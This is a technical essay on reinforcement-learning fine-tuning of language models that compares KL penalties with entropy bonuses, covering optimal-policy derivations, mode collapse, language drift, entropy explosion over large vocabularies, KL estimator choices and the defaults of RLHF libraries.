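$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta\ln Z - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

$Z$ does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the maximum is at $\pi = \pi^*$. The optimal policy is therefore proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$. If the reference distribution is uniform, the KL penalty equals a plain entropy bonus up to a constant, and the optimal policy is proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$.

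In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) treat training with a KL penalty as updating a prior belief, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. They point out that maximising reward without the penalty turns the language model into a degenerate distribution.

If the second of three tokens earns a reward of 1, the others earn 0, and $\beta = 0.5$, the second token's weight grows by a factor of $e^2 \approx 7.4$.

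| Token | Reference probability | Reward | Optimum with KL penalty | Optimum with entropy bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0 | 0.31 | 0.11 |
| B | 0.20 | 1 | 0.65 | 0.79 |
| C | 0.10 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.11 |

The bonus gives A and C equal probability because they earn the same reward, while the penalty keeps A seven times as likely as C, as in the reference model. If C were a nonsensical token with a reference probability of one in a million, the penalty would keep its probability below one in a million, but the bonus would still raise it to 0.11.

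The KL penalty also leaves more entropy than the bonus in this example, 0.78 nats against 0.67, because the reference model and the reward favour different tokens. If A earned the reward instead, the entropy at the optimum would still be 0.67 nats with the bonus but only 0.25 with the penalty. This second case is common because a pretrained model's most likely token is often the right one. The penalty is therefore an imperfect substitute for a bonus with the same coefficient, at least when the goal is entropy for its own sake.

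Some developers use both terms. The PPO baseline in *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025), for example, subtracts a KL penalty from a right-or-wrong reward and adds an entropy bonus to the training objective. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, derive the optimum for this combination. With $c_2$ as the entropy coefficient,

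$$\pi^* \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}^{\,\beta/(\beta+c_2)}\; e^{\,r/(\beta+c_2)}$$

Adding an entropy bonus to the KL penalty flattens the reference distribution and weakens the effect of the reward. With $\beta = 0.05$ and $c_2 = 0.01$, the exponent on the reference probability is 5/6, so a one-in-a-million token counts as a one-in-100,000 token before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one.

### In the reward or in the loss

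These formulas treat the response as a single choice, but a real response is a long series of token choices, so it matters where the software puts each term.

In the usual RLHF setup, as described in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the reward model's score arrives at the end of the response, while each token gets its own KL penalty, estimated as $\beta(\ln\pi_\theta - \ln\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Since the penalty is part of the reward, each token's penalty also affects the advantages of earlier tokens. A token that tends to lead to text the reference model would rarely write gets a lower advantage, even if the token itself is ordinary.

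PPO's entropy bonus is a term in the loss. Its gradient changes the distribution at each position the policy visits, but gives earlier tokens no credit for leading to that position. Suppose the only possible responses are Ax, Ay and B, where each letter is a token, and all three earn the same reward. A bonus in the loss evens out each choice separately, so the policy picks A half the time, and Ax, Ay and B have probabilities of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. If entropy counts as part of the reward, starting with A earns extra because another choice follows. The policy then picks A two-thirds of the time, and all three responses are equally likely.

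A KL penalty can go in the reward, as in OpenAI's InstructGPT, or in the loss, as in GRPO. *EMA Policy Gradient* (Zhang and Ba, 2026) shows that with the penalty in the reward, each token's update depends on the log-ratios between policy and reference from that token to the end of the response, while with the penalty in the loss, it depends only on the log-ratio at that token. Zhang and Ba recommend putting the penalty in the loss for reasoning tasks, where responses are long and rewards are reliable. Their main gains over GRPO aren't evidence for this advice, because GRPO already puts the penalty there.

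Moving the penalty into the loss can also remove the hidden entropy bonus. Computing the exact KL divergence requires a sum over the whole vocabulary at every position, so most software estimates it from the sampled token. Zhang and Ba show that the simplest estimator, the log-ratio that works in the reward, has an average gradient of zero in the loss. If a developer moves this estimator into the loss, the penalty still appears in the logs but has no systematic effect on the policy.

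GRPO uses a different estimator, whose average gradient is that of the forward KL divergence, in which the policy and the reference model swap places:

$$\text{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi) = -H(\pi_{\text{ref}}) - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\ln \pi]$$

The only entropy in this formula is the reference model's, which is constant, so GRPO's KL penalty contains no entropy bonus. It still resists collapse, because it pushes each logit in proportion to $\pi_{\text{ref},i} - \pi_i$. For a policy of (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) and the same reference model as before, it pushes down the top token's logit with an average strength of $0.28\beta$, nearly five times the $0.06\beta$ of the penalty in the original decomposition. The estimate is noisy, however, because much of the push comes from tokens that the policy rarely samples. Results from GRPO with a KL penalty may therefore not hold for the penalty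 in PPO.

### How much entropy the penalty preserves

When the KL coefficient is small, the optimal policy is nearly deterministic. GX-Chen and colleagues consider two responses that are equally likely under the reference model and differ in reward by 0.1. With $\beta = 0.001$, a value they describe as common, the optimal policy makes the better response $e^{100}$ times as likely, a factor of more than $10^{43}$. Replacing the penalty with an entropy bonus that has the same coefficient gives the same factor. Using both lowers it only to $e^{50}$, so the policy would still almost never produce the worse response.

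Their other main result concerns responses with equal rewards, which are normal when a program gives every correct answer a reward of 1. At the optimum of KL-regularised training, the ratio between the probabilities of two correct answers is the same as in the reference model, whatever the value of $\beta$. If the reference model prefers one correct solution to another by nine to one, the optimal policy will too.

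On its own, an entropy bonus would make the two solutions equally likely. Alongside a KL penalty of equal strength, it would reduce the ratio between them from 9:1 to 3:1. This is the clearest theoretical case for keeping the bonus in addition to the penalty, but the bonus flattens the distribution over wrong answers in the same way.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) seems to draw the opposite conclusion from the same optimal-policy formula. It argues that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse if the reference model gives every option some probability, because the optimal policy then does too. Both results are correct, but they rest on different definitions of collapse. The definition that GX-Chen and colleagues use is more relevant to training, because a response with a probability of $10^{-43}$ is possible but sampling will not produce it in practice.

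They tested their argument by asking Qwen2.5-3B for a random integer that was either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either answer in the right format. With KL coefficients from 0.001 to 0.03 and several random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up always giving the same answer. For most, that answer was 1, which the base model already gave more often.

The optimum explains only part of this. It would preserve the base model's ratio of 1s to 2s, so 2 should disappear only if it was already very rare, and no run should settle on 2. The random drift that Huang and colleagues describe could explain the rest, since small coefficients do little to counter it. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a weak KL penalty fails to preserve variety, but weaker evidence that the objective alone causes the loss.

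Their remedy adjusts the reward for each response above a quality threshold to cancel the reference model's preference, so that all good responses are equally likely at the optimum. Many runs with this change produced 1s and 2s almost equally often. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also favours changing the reward term. It argues that maximising expected reward creates the pressure towards collapse, and that a KL penalty opposes this pressure without removing it, and only with careful tuning.

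The optimum shows where training would end, but not how quickly it gets there. *ReToolSQL* (2026) reports that even a very small KL penalty made a difference when training Gemma 4 E4B to write database queries. Without a penalty, entropy fell from about 0.40 to 0.10 within 40 steps, and accuracy levelled off. Another run started with $\beta = 0.005$, lowered it to 0.001 at step 40 and removed the penalty at step 80. Entropy fell more slowly in that run, and accuracy kept improving well beyond the point where the first run levelled off.

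With a right-or-wrong reward, the optimal policy for $\beta = 0.005$ puts almost no probability on wrong answers. The penalty helped anyway, presumably because it slowed the policy's movement towards that optimum. This supports the view that a KL penalty can serve in practice as an entropy bonus, though the comparison involves only two runs and neither used a bonus. Zheng and colleagues compared the two terms directly, using a learned reward model.

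### Setting the KL penalty to zero

The argument that the penalty makes the bonus redundant applies only while there is a penalty. Many developers who train with verifiable rewards set $\beta$ to zero. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, give three reasons:

- A program that checks answers by fixed rules, unlike a reward model, doesn't become less accurate when the policy moves away from familiar text.
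- Without the penalty, training no longer needs the reference model, which saves memory and computation.
- Removing the penalty may improve performance. For this they cite earlier work, and they set $\beta = 0$ throughout their own paper.

*Magistral* (2025), a report on a reasoning model, addresses entropy more directly. It considers using a KL penalty to control entropy, but finds that the penalty mainly hindered training because the policy was expected to move far from the original model.

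Replacing the reward model with a reliable checker removes only one of the two reasons Stiennon and colleagues gave for the KL penalty. The policy no longer needs to stay near familiar text, but it still has to explore. Setting $\beta = 0$ removes the entropy term $\beta H(\pi)$ along with the pull towards the reference model. In the three-token example, the optimal policy then always chooses B.

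When several responses are correct, even a tiny KL penalty makes it optimal to keep the reference model's ratio of probabilities between them. Without the penalty or an entropy bonus, every way of dividing the probability between them earns the same reward, so nothing in the objective opposes a random drift towards one. These are the two terms that act directly on the policy's entropy, so a developer who removes both has to rely on clipping, the data or some other method to keep entropy up. Restoring the bonus is one option, but it has had mixed results in practice.

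### Language drift

Restoring the entropy bonus doesn't bring back the other half of the KL penalty, which pulls the model towards text that the reference model was likely to produce. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) define language drift as the KL divergence of a model's output from human language. They prove that without such a pull, training on a reward for the final answer alone puts no upper limit on this drift. The reward depends only on the answer, so the reasoning before it can become arbitrarily strange without lowering the reward. Supervised fine-tuning does limit the drift, because the model has to keep matching a fixed set of examples.

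They trained three small base models on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. They used DAPO, a GRPO variant whose original recipe has no KL penalty, and compared the results with supervised fine-tuning. To measure readability, they gave three other language models the first part of each piece of reasoning, without the problem, and had them guess the answer it was leading to. The table compares versions of each model with similar accuracy. A negative difference means the reasoning from the reinforcement learning version was harder to follow.

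| Model | Accuracy before reinforcement learning | Accuracy after | Difference in readability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8% | 23% | −0.28 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 3% | 12% | −0.18 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 61% | 79% | +0.01 |

Accuracy before training counts a problem as solved if either the first or last answer in the output was correct, because the base models often kept generating text after answering. Sullivan and Koller conclude that drift accompanies learning new skills, since Qwen could already solve most of the problems. This is plausible, but the three models also differ in pretraining, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations. The other Llama and Gemma runs were also worse at following each other's reasoning than their supervised counterparts were, which suggests each run drifted in its own direction.

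They also prove that any limit on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach. The proof depends on an extreme case, so it is a weaker argument against a KL penalty than it sounds. A perfect policy gives wrong answers zero probability, which makes its divergence from human language infinite even if its reasoning is perfectly readable. The theorem doesn't establish how much a moderate limit would lower the reward, and they haven't yet tested this.

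Sullivan and Koller didn't try an entropy bonus, but there is little reason to expect one to prevent drift. The bonus depends only on how widely the policy spreads its probability, not on which tokens receive it, so garbled reasoning can get as large a bonus as clear reasoning. Keeping the text readable requires a term that refers to language. Sullivan and Koller cite DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model that mixed English and Chinese, where a penalty on the mixing made the text more readable but reduced performance.

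## Why the bonus behaves differently over a large vocabulary

The second argument for leaving out the entropy bonus applies with or without a KL penalty. The bonus pulls the policy towards the uniform distribution, which has the most entropy. An Atari player has at most 18 actions, and a random action is rarely disastrous. Qwen2.5-7B chooses from 152,064 tokens, and at any given position nearly all of them are wrong. *Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that on average fewer than five of those tokens had a probability above one in a million.

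### The push on each token

As in the earlier three-token example, the bonus pushes the logit of token $i$ in proportion to

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_i} = -p_i(\ln p_i + H)$$

*A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR* (2026) derives the formula as follows. Raising logit $i$ raises $p_i$ at the rate $p_i(1-p_i)$ and lowers every other $p_j$ at the rate $p_i p_j$. Differentiating the entropy and substituting these rates gives the formula.

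Suppose one token has a probability of 0.9 and 99,999 others share the remaining 0.1 equally. The entropy is 1.48 nats, and the push on the top logit is −1.23. Each of the others gets a push of only +0.000012, but together they get +1.23. With just three others sharing the 0.1, the push on the top logit would be −0.30. In general, for a top token with probability $p$ and $n$ equally likely alternatives, it is

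$$-p(1-p)\left[\ln\frac{p}{1-p} + \ln n\right]$$

The bonus's push grows only with the logarithm of the number of alternatives, so a vocabulary 25,000 times larger makes it about four times stronger. The bigger difference is that, in this example, all the probability the top token loses goes to the tail of very unlikely tokens.

An even spread over the other tokens is the worst case. Suppose a plausible runner-up has a probability of 0.099 and the remaining 99,998 tokens share 0.001. The entropy gradient is then −0.21 for the top logit, +0.20 for the runner-up's and +0.02 in total for the tail. The runner-up receives 99.5% of the probability that the top token loses in a small step along the ordinary gradient, and about 92% along the natural gradient, with the rest going to the tail. A real optimiser follows neither gradient exactly, but in both cases a single update to a confident, pretrained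 policy mostly moves probability between plausible tokens.

Hu and colleagues argue that the bonus pushes hardest on the least likely tokens. They add up the factor $|1 + \ln p_i|$ over all tokens with a probability below some threshold $\delta$, and prove that for a vocabulary of size $V$ the total is at least $(V - 1/\delta)\,|1 + \ln\delta|$. For Qwen2.5-7B and $\delta = 10^{-4}$, that is about 1.17 million at every position, and it accumulates over the length of the response. But the actual gradient multiplies each factor by roughly $p_i$, and $p \ln p$ goes to zero as $p$ does. They acknowledge that this omitted multiplier is small for tail tokens, and present the total as a diagnostic of the objective, not a measure of the update. The total is good evidence that the bonus acts on a huge number of useless tokens, but not that it acts on them strongly.

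### How large a coefficient the optimum allows

Small pushes can still add up, because the bonus applies in every batch. The place to look is therefore the policy that training would eventually reach. With an entropy bonus of strength $\lambda$ and no KL penalty, the optimal policy is proportional to $e^{r/\lambda}$. If one choice out of $n$ earns a reward of 1 and the rest earn nothing, the policy keeps 99% of its probability on the right choice only if

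$$\lambda \le \frac{1}{\ln\big(99(n-1)\big)}$$

| One correct choice among | Number of choices | Largest $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|
| Four actions | 4 | 0.18 |
| The tokens of a vocabulary | 100,000 | 0.06 |
| All responses of 1,000 tokens | $100{,}000^{1000}$ | 0.00009 |

The larger vocabulary lowers the limit on the entropy coefficient by a factor of three. Response length lowers it by a further factor of about 700, to less than a hundredth of the 0.01 that PPO used on Atari. Allowing for different wordings raises the limit only to 0.00011, even if ten tokens would do equally well at every position.

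The last row is a worst case, however, and PPO doesn't optimise exactly this objective. The calculation counts the entropy of the whole response as part of the reward, which favours a wrong first token because the other 999 tokens are then free to vary. PPO's bonus is a term in the loss and doesn't reward a token for the entropy of later ones. With exact gradients, the bonus and the reward balance when each token's probability is proportional to $e^{Q/\lambda}$, where $Q$ is the policy's chance of producing a correct response after choosing that token. For the same single correct response of 1,000 tokens, $\lambda$ can then be as high as 0.04.

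That figure is too generous for ordinary text, because it assumes that any wrong token ruins the response. *PAEC* (Yang, Liu et al., 2026) points out that many tokens in a chain of reasoning are formatting, connectives or rhetoric with little influence on the solution. If every wrong token at some position lowered the chance of success by only one percentage point, the limit on $\lambda$ there would fall from 0.06 to 0.0006, and with $\lambda = 0.001$ the right token would have a probability of only 18%. In this calculation the bonus does most of its damage at the positions that matter least, because choosing the right token there adds little to the expected reward.

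### Shen's two propositions

Shen turned the argument about vocabulary and length into two bounds on a policy's shortfall, the gap between the best achievable expected reward on a prompt, $V^*$, and the policy's own expected reward, $V$. Both bounds assume a tabular policy, as the covariance rule does. The formulas below use $T$ for the length of a response, which Shen writes as $H$, and $\mathcal{H}$ for the entropy summed over a response.

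The first proposition covers training without a bonus, and has two parts:

$$\|\nabla V\| \le 2\mathcal{H}, \qquad\quad V^* - V \le \frac{\epsilon}{C} \ \text{ whenever } \ \|\nabla V\| \le \epsilon$$

According to the first part, the gradient of the expected reward can't be larger than twice the entropy. So when entropy collapses, learning stops, whether or not the policy has found the right answers. The second part limits how bad a policy can be once its gradient is small. The constant $C$ is the policy's probability of producing the most likely optimal response, divided by $\sqrt{T}$ and by the number of prompts. If the policy still gives an optimal response a reasonable probability, a small gradient means it is close to optimal. If it gives almost no probability to any optimal response, $C$ is close to zero, and the policy may have stopped learning while still wrong.

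With a bonus, and with $\epsilon$ now limiting the gradient of the combined objective, the second proposition can be rearranged as

$$V^* - V \le \frac{\epsilon^2}{2\lambda\, C_\lambda} + \lambda\big(T\ln|\mathcal{A}| - \ln|\mathcal{A}^*|\big)$$

Here $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the vocabulary size and $|\mathcal{A}^*|$ is the number of optimal responses. The first term shows the benefit of the bonus, because once the gradient is small, $\epsilon^2$ is much smaller than $\epsilon$, and the same remaining gradient can guarantee a smaller shortfall. The second term is a bias that further training does not remove. $T\ln|\mathcal{A}|$ is the entropy of a policy that picks every token uniformly at random, and $\ln|\mathcal{A}^*|$ is the maximum entropy of a policy that produces only optimal responses. The bias therefore grows with response length, the logarithm of the vocabulary size, and the rarity of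 optimal responses.

For a single correct response of 1,000 tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000, the bracket comes to 11,513 nats. With $\lambda = 0.001$, the bias term is 11.5, but no response can earn more than 1, so the bound doesn't exclude any possible shortfall. The table above shows how loose the bound is. With $\lambda$ just under 0.00009, the optimal policy succeeds 99% of the time, yet the bias term allows for a shortfall of 1. Even a tighter upper bound wouldn't prove that the bonus makes the policy worse.

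Most importantly, the bound does not reflect that a pretrained language model starts with entropy far below the maximum. The proof replaces the policy's own entropy with the maximum possible, $T\ln|\mathcal{A}|$. Using 500 nats instead, or 0.5 per token, cuts the bias term from 11.5 to 0.5. This lower figure holds only while entropy stays low, and the bonus pushes entropy up.

The same concentrated start makes the benefit harder to obtain. $C_\lambda$ contains the square of the smallest probability that the policy gives to any token, and Shen's proof also divides it by the number of possible partial responses. When most tokens have probabilities below one in a million, $C_\lambda$ is below $10^{-12}$ even before that division, so the first term is very large unless the gradient is almost zero. For the constant in the bound without a bonus, it is enough that one good response is likely, as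 it tends to be after pretraining. Shen's theory therefore predicts faster convergence mainly for policies that start out nearly uniform.

Both propositions also leave out clipping and parameters shared between contexts, and the second counts entropy as part of the reward.

### A test with 100,000 actions

Shen checked the idea on an artificial task with 100,000 actions and a single step, so response length could not affect the results. Between 1 and 15 actions were optimal and earned a reward of 1, another 500 earned 0.2, and the rest earned nothing. To imitate pretraining, Shen drew the initial logits of the optimal actions and of 500 random others from a normal distribution with mean 1, and the remaining logits from one with mean 0. Shen tuned the coefficient separately for each setting and averaged the results over 20 runs.

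Training with the entropy bonus did better than training without it when 10 or 15 actions were optimal. The bonus gave no gain with fewer than five optimal actions or, according to another passage in the paper, with exactly five. This fits the claim that the bonus becomes less useful as correct choices become rarer.

Shen's experiment doesn't support the bias term as the explanation. With one step and the coefficients Shen used, 0.0005 to 0.0007, that term never exceeds about 0.008, less than 1% of the reward for an optimal action. A more likely reason is that the extra randomness went almost entirely to actions that earned nothing. Shen also argues that pulling each of 100,000 probabilities towards 1/100,000 does little to raise the few that matter.

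The imitation of pretraining is also weak. The starting policy has an entropy of about 11.0 nats out of a possible 11.5. Even when there are 15 optimal actions, their combined probability is about 0.04%, so the first batch of 64 samples has less than a 3% chance of containing one. The task is mainly a search for a rare action among nearly equal alternatives, whereas a language model often has a good next token among its few most likely. Shen's remedy, which leaves unlikely tokens out of the entropy calculation, relies on good tokens being among the likely ones.

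### How small errors compound

The tail matters more over a whole response than at a single position, because the policy has thousands of chances to draw from it. *TRE* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) estimates the chance that a response of $T$ tokens stays coherent as $(1-\epsilon)^T$, where $\epsilon$ is the probability mass that moves to invalid tokens at each step.

| Leak per token, $\epsilon$ | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 8,000 tokens |
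|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 99.9% | 99% | 92% |
| 0.0001 | 99% | 90% | 45% |
| 0.001 | 90% | 37% | 0.03% |

A leak of 0.001 is easy to overlook. Spread over 100,000 tokens, it gives each one an average probability of one in 100 million.

The arithmetic is correct if the leak is the same at every position and one invalid token always ruins the response. The second condition is too strict. *Right Answer, Wrong Tokens* (Lou, Xu et al., 2026) used Claude Opus 5.5 to mark local errors in above-average responses during the first 50 GRPO updates of Qwen3-1.7B-Base. The marked passages totalled between 1,942 and 3,119 tokens at each checkpoint examined. A response can therefore contain some bad tokens and still score above average, so the percentages in the table are too low for a model that can recover.

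Huang and colleagues tested how response length changes the effect of the entropy bonus in PPO, using rewards from a program that checked answers and no KL penalty. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on competition maths and on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target, and varied the maximum response length. With limits of 512 tokens for maths and 32 for Countdown, entropy coefficients of 0.001 and 0.0001 improved accuracy. With limits of 4,096 tokens or more, every coefficient they tried lowered accuracy on maths. On Countdown, even 0.0001 no longer helped at a limit of 512 tokens.

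Compounding would produce this pattern, but the experiment varied the length limit, not the size of the tail. A longer limit also changes which solutions fit, so other explanations remain possible. A slight leak also can't explain the largest losses. With a coefficient of 0.01, Countdown accuracy fell by 30 points at a limit of 32 tokens. Under the formula, that drop would require a leak of at least 2% per token. At 512 tokens, the same coefficient lowered accuracy by 64.1 points, nearly all the accuracy the model had without a bonus.

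With the smaller coefficient of 0.001, compounding did little damage on maths, even with an 8,192-token limit. The 1.5B model lost 0.4 points, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gained 0.14.

### From a leak to an explosion

An entropy explosion needs more than a steady leak, because something has to make the rise feed itself. The formulas above suggest one such loop. At a single position, suppose that the right token raises the chance of success by $\Delta$ compared with any other. The reward then pushes its logit up by $p(1-p)\Delta$, and the bonus pushes it down by

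$$\lambda\, p(1-p)\left[\ln\frac{p}{1-p} + \ln n\right]$$

As $p$ falls, the bracketed term shrinks, so the reward again outweighs the entropy bonus and the policy stabilizes. If $\Delta$ stayed fixed, the entropy would not explode.

In a long response, $\Delta$ depends on what the policy does afterwards. The right token is worth less if the policy will probably go wrong later, so mistakes at some positions weaken the reward's effect at all earlier ones, while the bonus stays as strong. In the example of a single correct response of 1,000 tokens, a policy can balance the reward against a bonus with a coefficient of 0.04 and still succeed 99.9% of the time. At 0.05, no balance with frequent success exists, and the policy moves towards the uniform distribution. In GRPO, if every response in a group fails, only the bonus still acts on the policy.

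This loop follows mathematically for an idealised policy with exact gradients and one correct response, but its role in real training is conjecture. *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports an entropy explosion at a coefficient of only 0.005, far below the threshold in the example. Positions where a wrong token reduces the reward only slightly would lower the threshold, which might explain the gap, but this is untested.

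Jiang and colleagues conjecture instead that an unlikely token puts the model in an unfamiliar context, where it is less certain what comes next and so more likely to pick another unlikely token. This chain reaction is plausible, but it can't fully explain the explosion. In the model they examined afterward, the distribution was nearly uniform even for the first token of the response, which comes before any mistake could occur. Training itself must have flattened that distribution, though a chain reaction could have made later positions worse.

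Three other processes could help a rise in entropy along:

- In GRPO, the errors that Lou and colleagues found share the positive advantage of the successful responses around them. A bonus that puts more tail tokens into successful responses would therefore also get more of them rewarded.
- Luo, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *STARE*, derive a loop between training steps. Higher entropy brings more rare tokens into the next batch, and rewarding rare tokens raises entropy again. They derived it for a method that gives such tokens extra weight, so applying it to the bonus is an extrapolation.
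- The software that generates responses computes slightly different probabilities from the software that trains on them. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning*, prove that the limit on this error in a token's log-probability is proportional to $1-p$, so it is ten times higher for a tail token than for one with a probability of 0.9. The errors add up over a response and make the gradient less reliable. More sampling from the tail should make this worse, but their analysis doesn't include an entropy bonus.

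## What RLHF implementations do, and the direct test with a reward model

OpenAI's original RLHF code, from 2019, seems to have had no entropy bonus. This was years before researchers worked out how the term behaves over a large vocabulary. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023) describes rewriting the code and closely matching its learning curves on two writing-style tasks. Its checklist covers details as small as padding tokens and a constant in the optimiser, but doesn't include an entropy bonus. This omission is weaker evidence than an explicit statement, but the curves would have been hard to match if the rewrite had lacked a term that strongly affected training.

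The 2019 code did have a KL penalty on every token. Its coefficient started at 0.15 and then adjusted itself to keep the divergence near 6 nats per response:

$$\beta \leftarrow \beta\left[1 + \text{clip}\left(\frac{\text{KL}}{6} - 1,\ -0.2,\ 0.2\right)\frac{n}{10{,}000}\right]$$

Here $n$ is the number of responses the policy samples between adjustments. If the divergence stays above 7.2 nats, $\beta$ grows by about 22% every 10,000 responses, and if it stays below 4.8 nats, $\beta$ shrinks by about 18%. OpenAI also scaled the reward model's scores to a standard deviation of 1. At the starting coefficient, a divergence of 6 nats therefore lowers the reward by 0.9, nearly one standard deviation of those scores.

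That target lets the policy specialise but not collapse. A policy that samples only from a favoured 1 in 400 of the reference model's responses has a divergence of about 6 nats, because $e^6 \approx 403$. A policy that always gives the same response to a prompt has a divergence equal to minus the log-probability of that response under the reference model. Responses in these tasks had 24 tokens, so even if the reference model gave each token a probability of one half, the divergence would be 16.6 nats, and the code would keep raising $\beta$. With a penalty like this, there was little need for a separate term to prevent collapse.

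### Defaults in current libraries

Most developers now use a library instead of writing PPO themselves. *PPO Trainer*, which documents the PPO settings in Hugging Face's TRL library, lists a KL coefficient of 0.05 but no entropy coefficient. TRL's code builds on a follow-up to the reproduction of OpenAI's work, so it may have inherited the omission.

Other libraries make the term optional. OpenRLHF's *RL Training Guide* and verl's *Config Explanation* both list an entropy coefficient among their settings. *Add entropy loss* (pbokc, 2025), a code contribution accepted in November 2025, added an optional entropy bonus to the SkyRL library. The table also includes PPO-max, the RLHF recipe that Zheng and colleagues chose after their experiments.

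| Implementation | Version or date | Entropy bonus | KL penalty | Reason given for the entropy setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's RLHF code | 2019 | None described | On, 0.15 at first, then adaptive | None |
| PPO-max | 2023 | None | On | No obvious advantage over the KL penalty, and hard to tune |
| TRL | Development version | No setting for it | On, 0.05 | None |
| OpenRLHF | 0.10.2 | Optional, 0 in the main example | On, 0.01 | None |
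| verl | 0.3.x | On, 0.001 | Off in the loss | None |
| verl | October 2026 | Off, 0 | Off, 0.001 if switched on | None |
| SkyRL | November 2025 | Optional | Optional | None |

Only Zheng and colleagues give a reason for leaving the bonus out. Stiennon and colleagues come close by saying that their KL penalty acts as an entropy bonus. For the libraries, any explanation is an inference. Their developers may have copied earlier code, wanted to save memory, or regarded zero as the neutral value for an optional term.

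RLlib, the general-purpose reinforcement learning library in the Ray project, also sets PPO's entropy coefficient to 0 by default. PyTorch's TorchRL uses 0.01, the value from the Atari experiments. In *Tuning entropy in PPO*, a post on Ray's forum, a user asks why RLlib's default is 0 and reports that higher coefficients and decaying schedules mostly made models worse. One user's trials are only anecdotal evidence, but they show that developers outside language modelling faced the same choice.

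Some researchers do use an entropy bonus, as in the PPO baseline of *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression*. Others may have used one without mentioning it, because verl's default has changed. Its documentation dates the change to "v0.3.x", but the page for that version still has a coefficient of 0.001 in its sample settings, while the page for version 0.4.1 has 0. If a paper reports only that it used verl's defaults, the reader needs the exact version to know whether training included the bonus.

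The current verl defaults also weaken the usual justification for leaving the bonus out. verl's *Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO)* explains that the library leaves the KL penalty off in both the reward and the loss unless the user turns it on. Someone who accepts every default therefore trains with neither a KL penalty nor an entropy bonus. The default setup uses a set of school maths problems and no reward model, and developers often drop the KL penalty for such tasks. But a developer who uses a learned reward model with verl has to turn the penalty on before it can substitute for an entropy bonus.

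Similarly, OpenRLHF's main example trains a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on maths with an entropy coefficient of 0 and a KL coefficient of 0.00001. The entropy part of the KL penalty is a thousand times weaker than the bonus PPO used on Atari, so the two terms provide almost no protection against a loss of entropy.

### The choice of KL estimator

Switching the KL penalty on doesn't guarantee that it resists the loss of entropy. Libraries estimate the divergence from the sampled token and offer several formulas for doing so. With $\rho = \pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi$ for that token, the usual three are

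$$k_1 = -\ln\rho, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(\ln\rho)^2, \qquad k_3 = \rho - 1 - \ln\rho$$

Here $k_1$ is the plain log-ratio that standard RLHF subtracts from the reward, and $k_3$ is the estimator that GRPO puts in its loss. TRL subtracts the estimate from the reward and uses $k_1$ by default, but lets the user choose $k_3$. Hugging Face's documentation says $k_3$ has lower variance and quotes a judgement that it "appears to be a strictly better estimator". OpenRLHF's guide calls $k_1$ "the only sensible choice" for a penalty in the reward.

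A small example shows why OpenRLHF's advice is right. It uses the same reference distribution as the earlier examples, but the policy now puts nearly all its probability on token A.

| Token | Policy | Reference | Penalty with $k_1$ | Penalty with $k_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.34 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.01 | 0.20 | −3.00 | 16.00 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.10 | −2.30 | 6.70 |
| Average over the policy | | | 0.28 | 0.28 |

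Both estimators have the correct average, 0.28 nats, so the logged divergence looks the same, but they have opposite effects on training. With $k_1$, the policy gets extra reward when it samples B or C, which have become less likely, while with $k_3$ it gets a large penalty. Averaged over samples, $k_1$ pushes A's logit down with a strength of $0.06\beta$, and $k_3$ pushes it up with a strength of $0.22\beta$. A developer who chose $k_3$ for its lower variance would therefore make the KL penalty contribute to collapse instead of guarding against it. When the policy is still close to the reference model, using $k_3$ in the reward has almost no effect.

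For a KL penalty in the loss, OpenRLHF's guide instead rules out $k_1$, which has no average effect there, and allows $k_2$ and $k_3$. The average gradient of $k_2$ includes an entropy bonus, but $k_3$, which GRPO uses, contains none in the loss. OpenRLHF's maths example uses $k_2$. By default, verl uses $k_3$ for a penalty in the loss, but users can add a plus sign to the setting to get the gradient of $k_2$. If a paper reports only "a KL penalty of 0.001", readers therefore can't tell whether the penalty included an entropy bonus.

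### What the bonus costs in memory

PPO's clipped term depends only on the probability of the sampled token at each position, while entropy depends on the probability of every token in the vocabulary. For 8,192 positions and a vocabulary of 150,000, that is 1.2 billion numbers, and each 32-bit copy of them takes about 4.9 GB. For one response at the 64,000-token limit in OpenRLHF's example, a copy would take 38 GB, nearly half the memory of an 80 GB GPU.

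Training needs the first copy of the logits even without the bonus, because turning the sampled token's logit into a probability requires a sum over the whole vocabulary. Simple code for the bonus uses extra memory because it calculates the entropy in steps, such as computing all the probabilities and then multiplying them by the logits, and training software normally keeps these intermediate results until it has computed the gradient. The entropy calculation takes little compute, around a million operations per token compared with about 14 billion for one pass through a model with 7 billion parameters.

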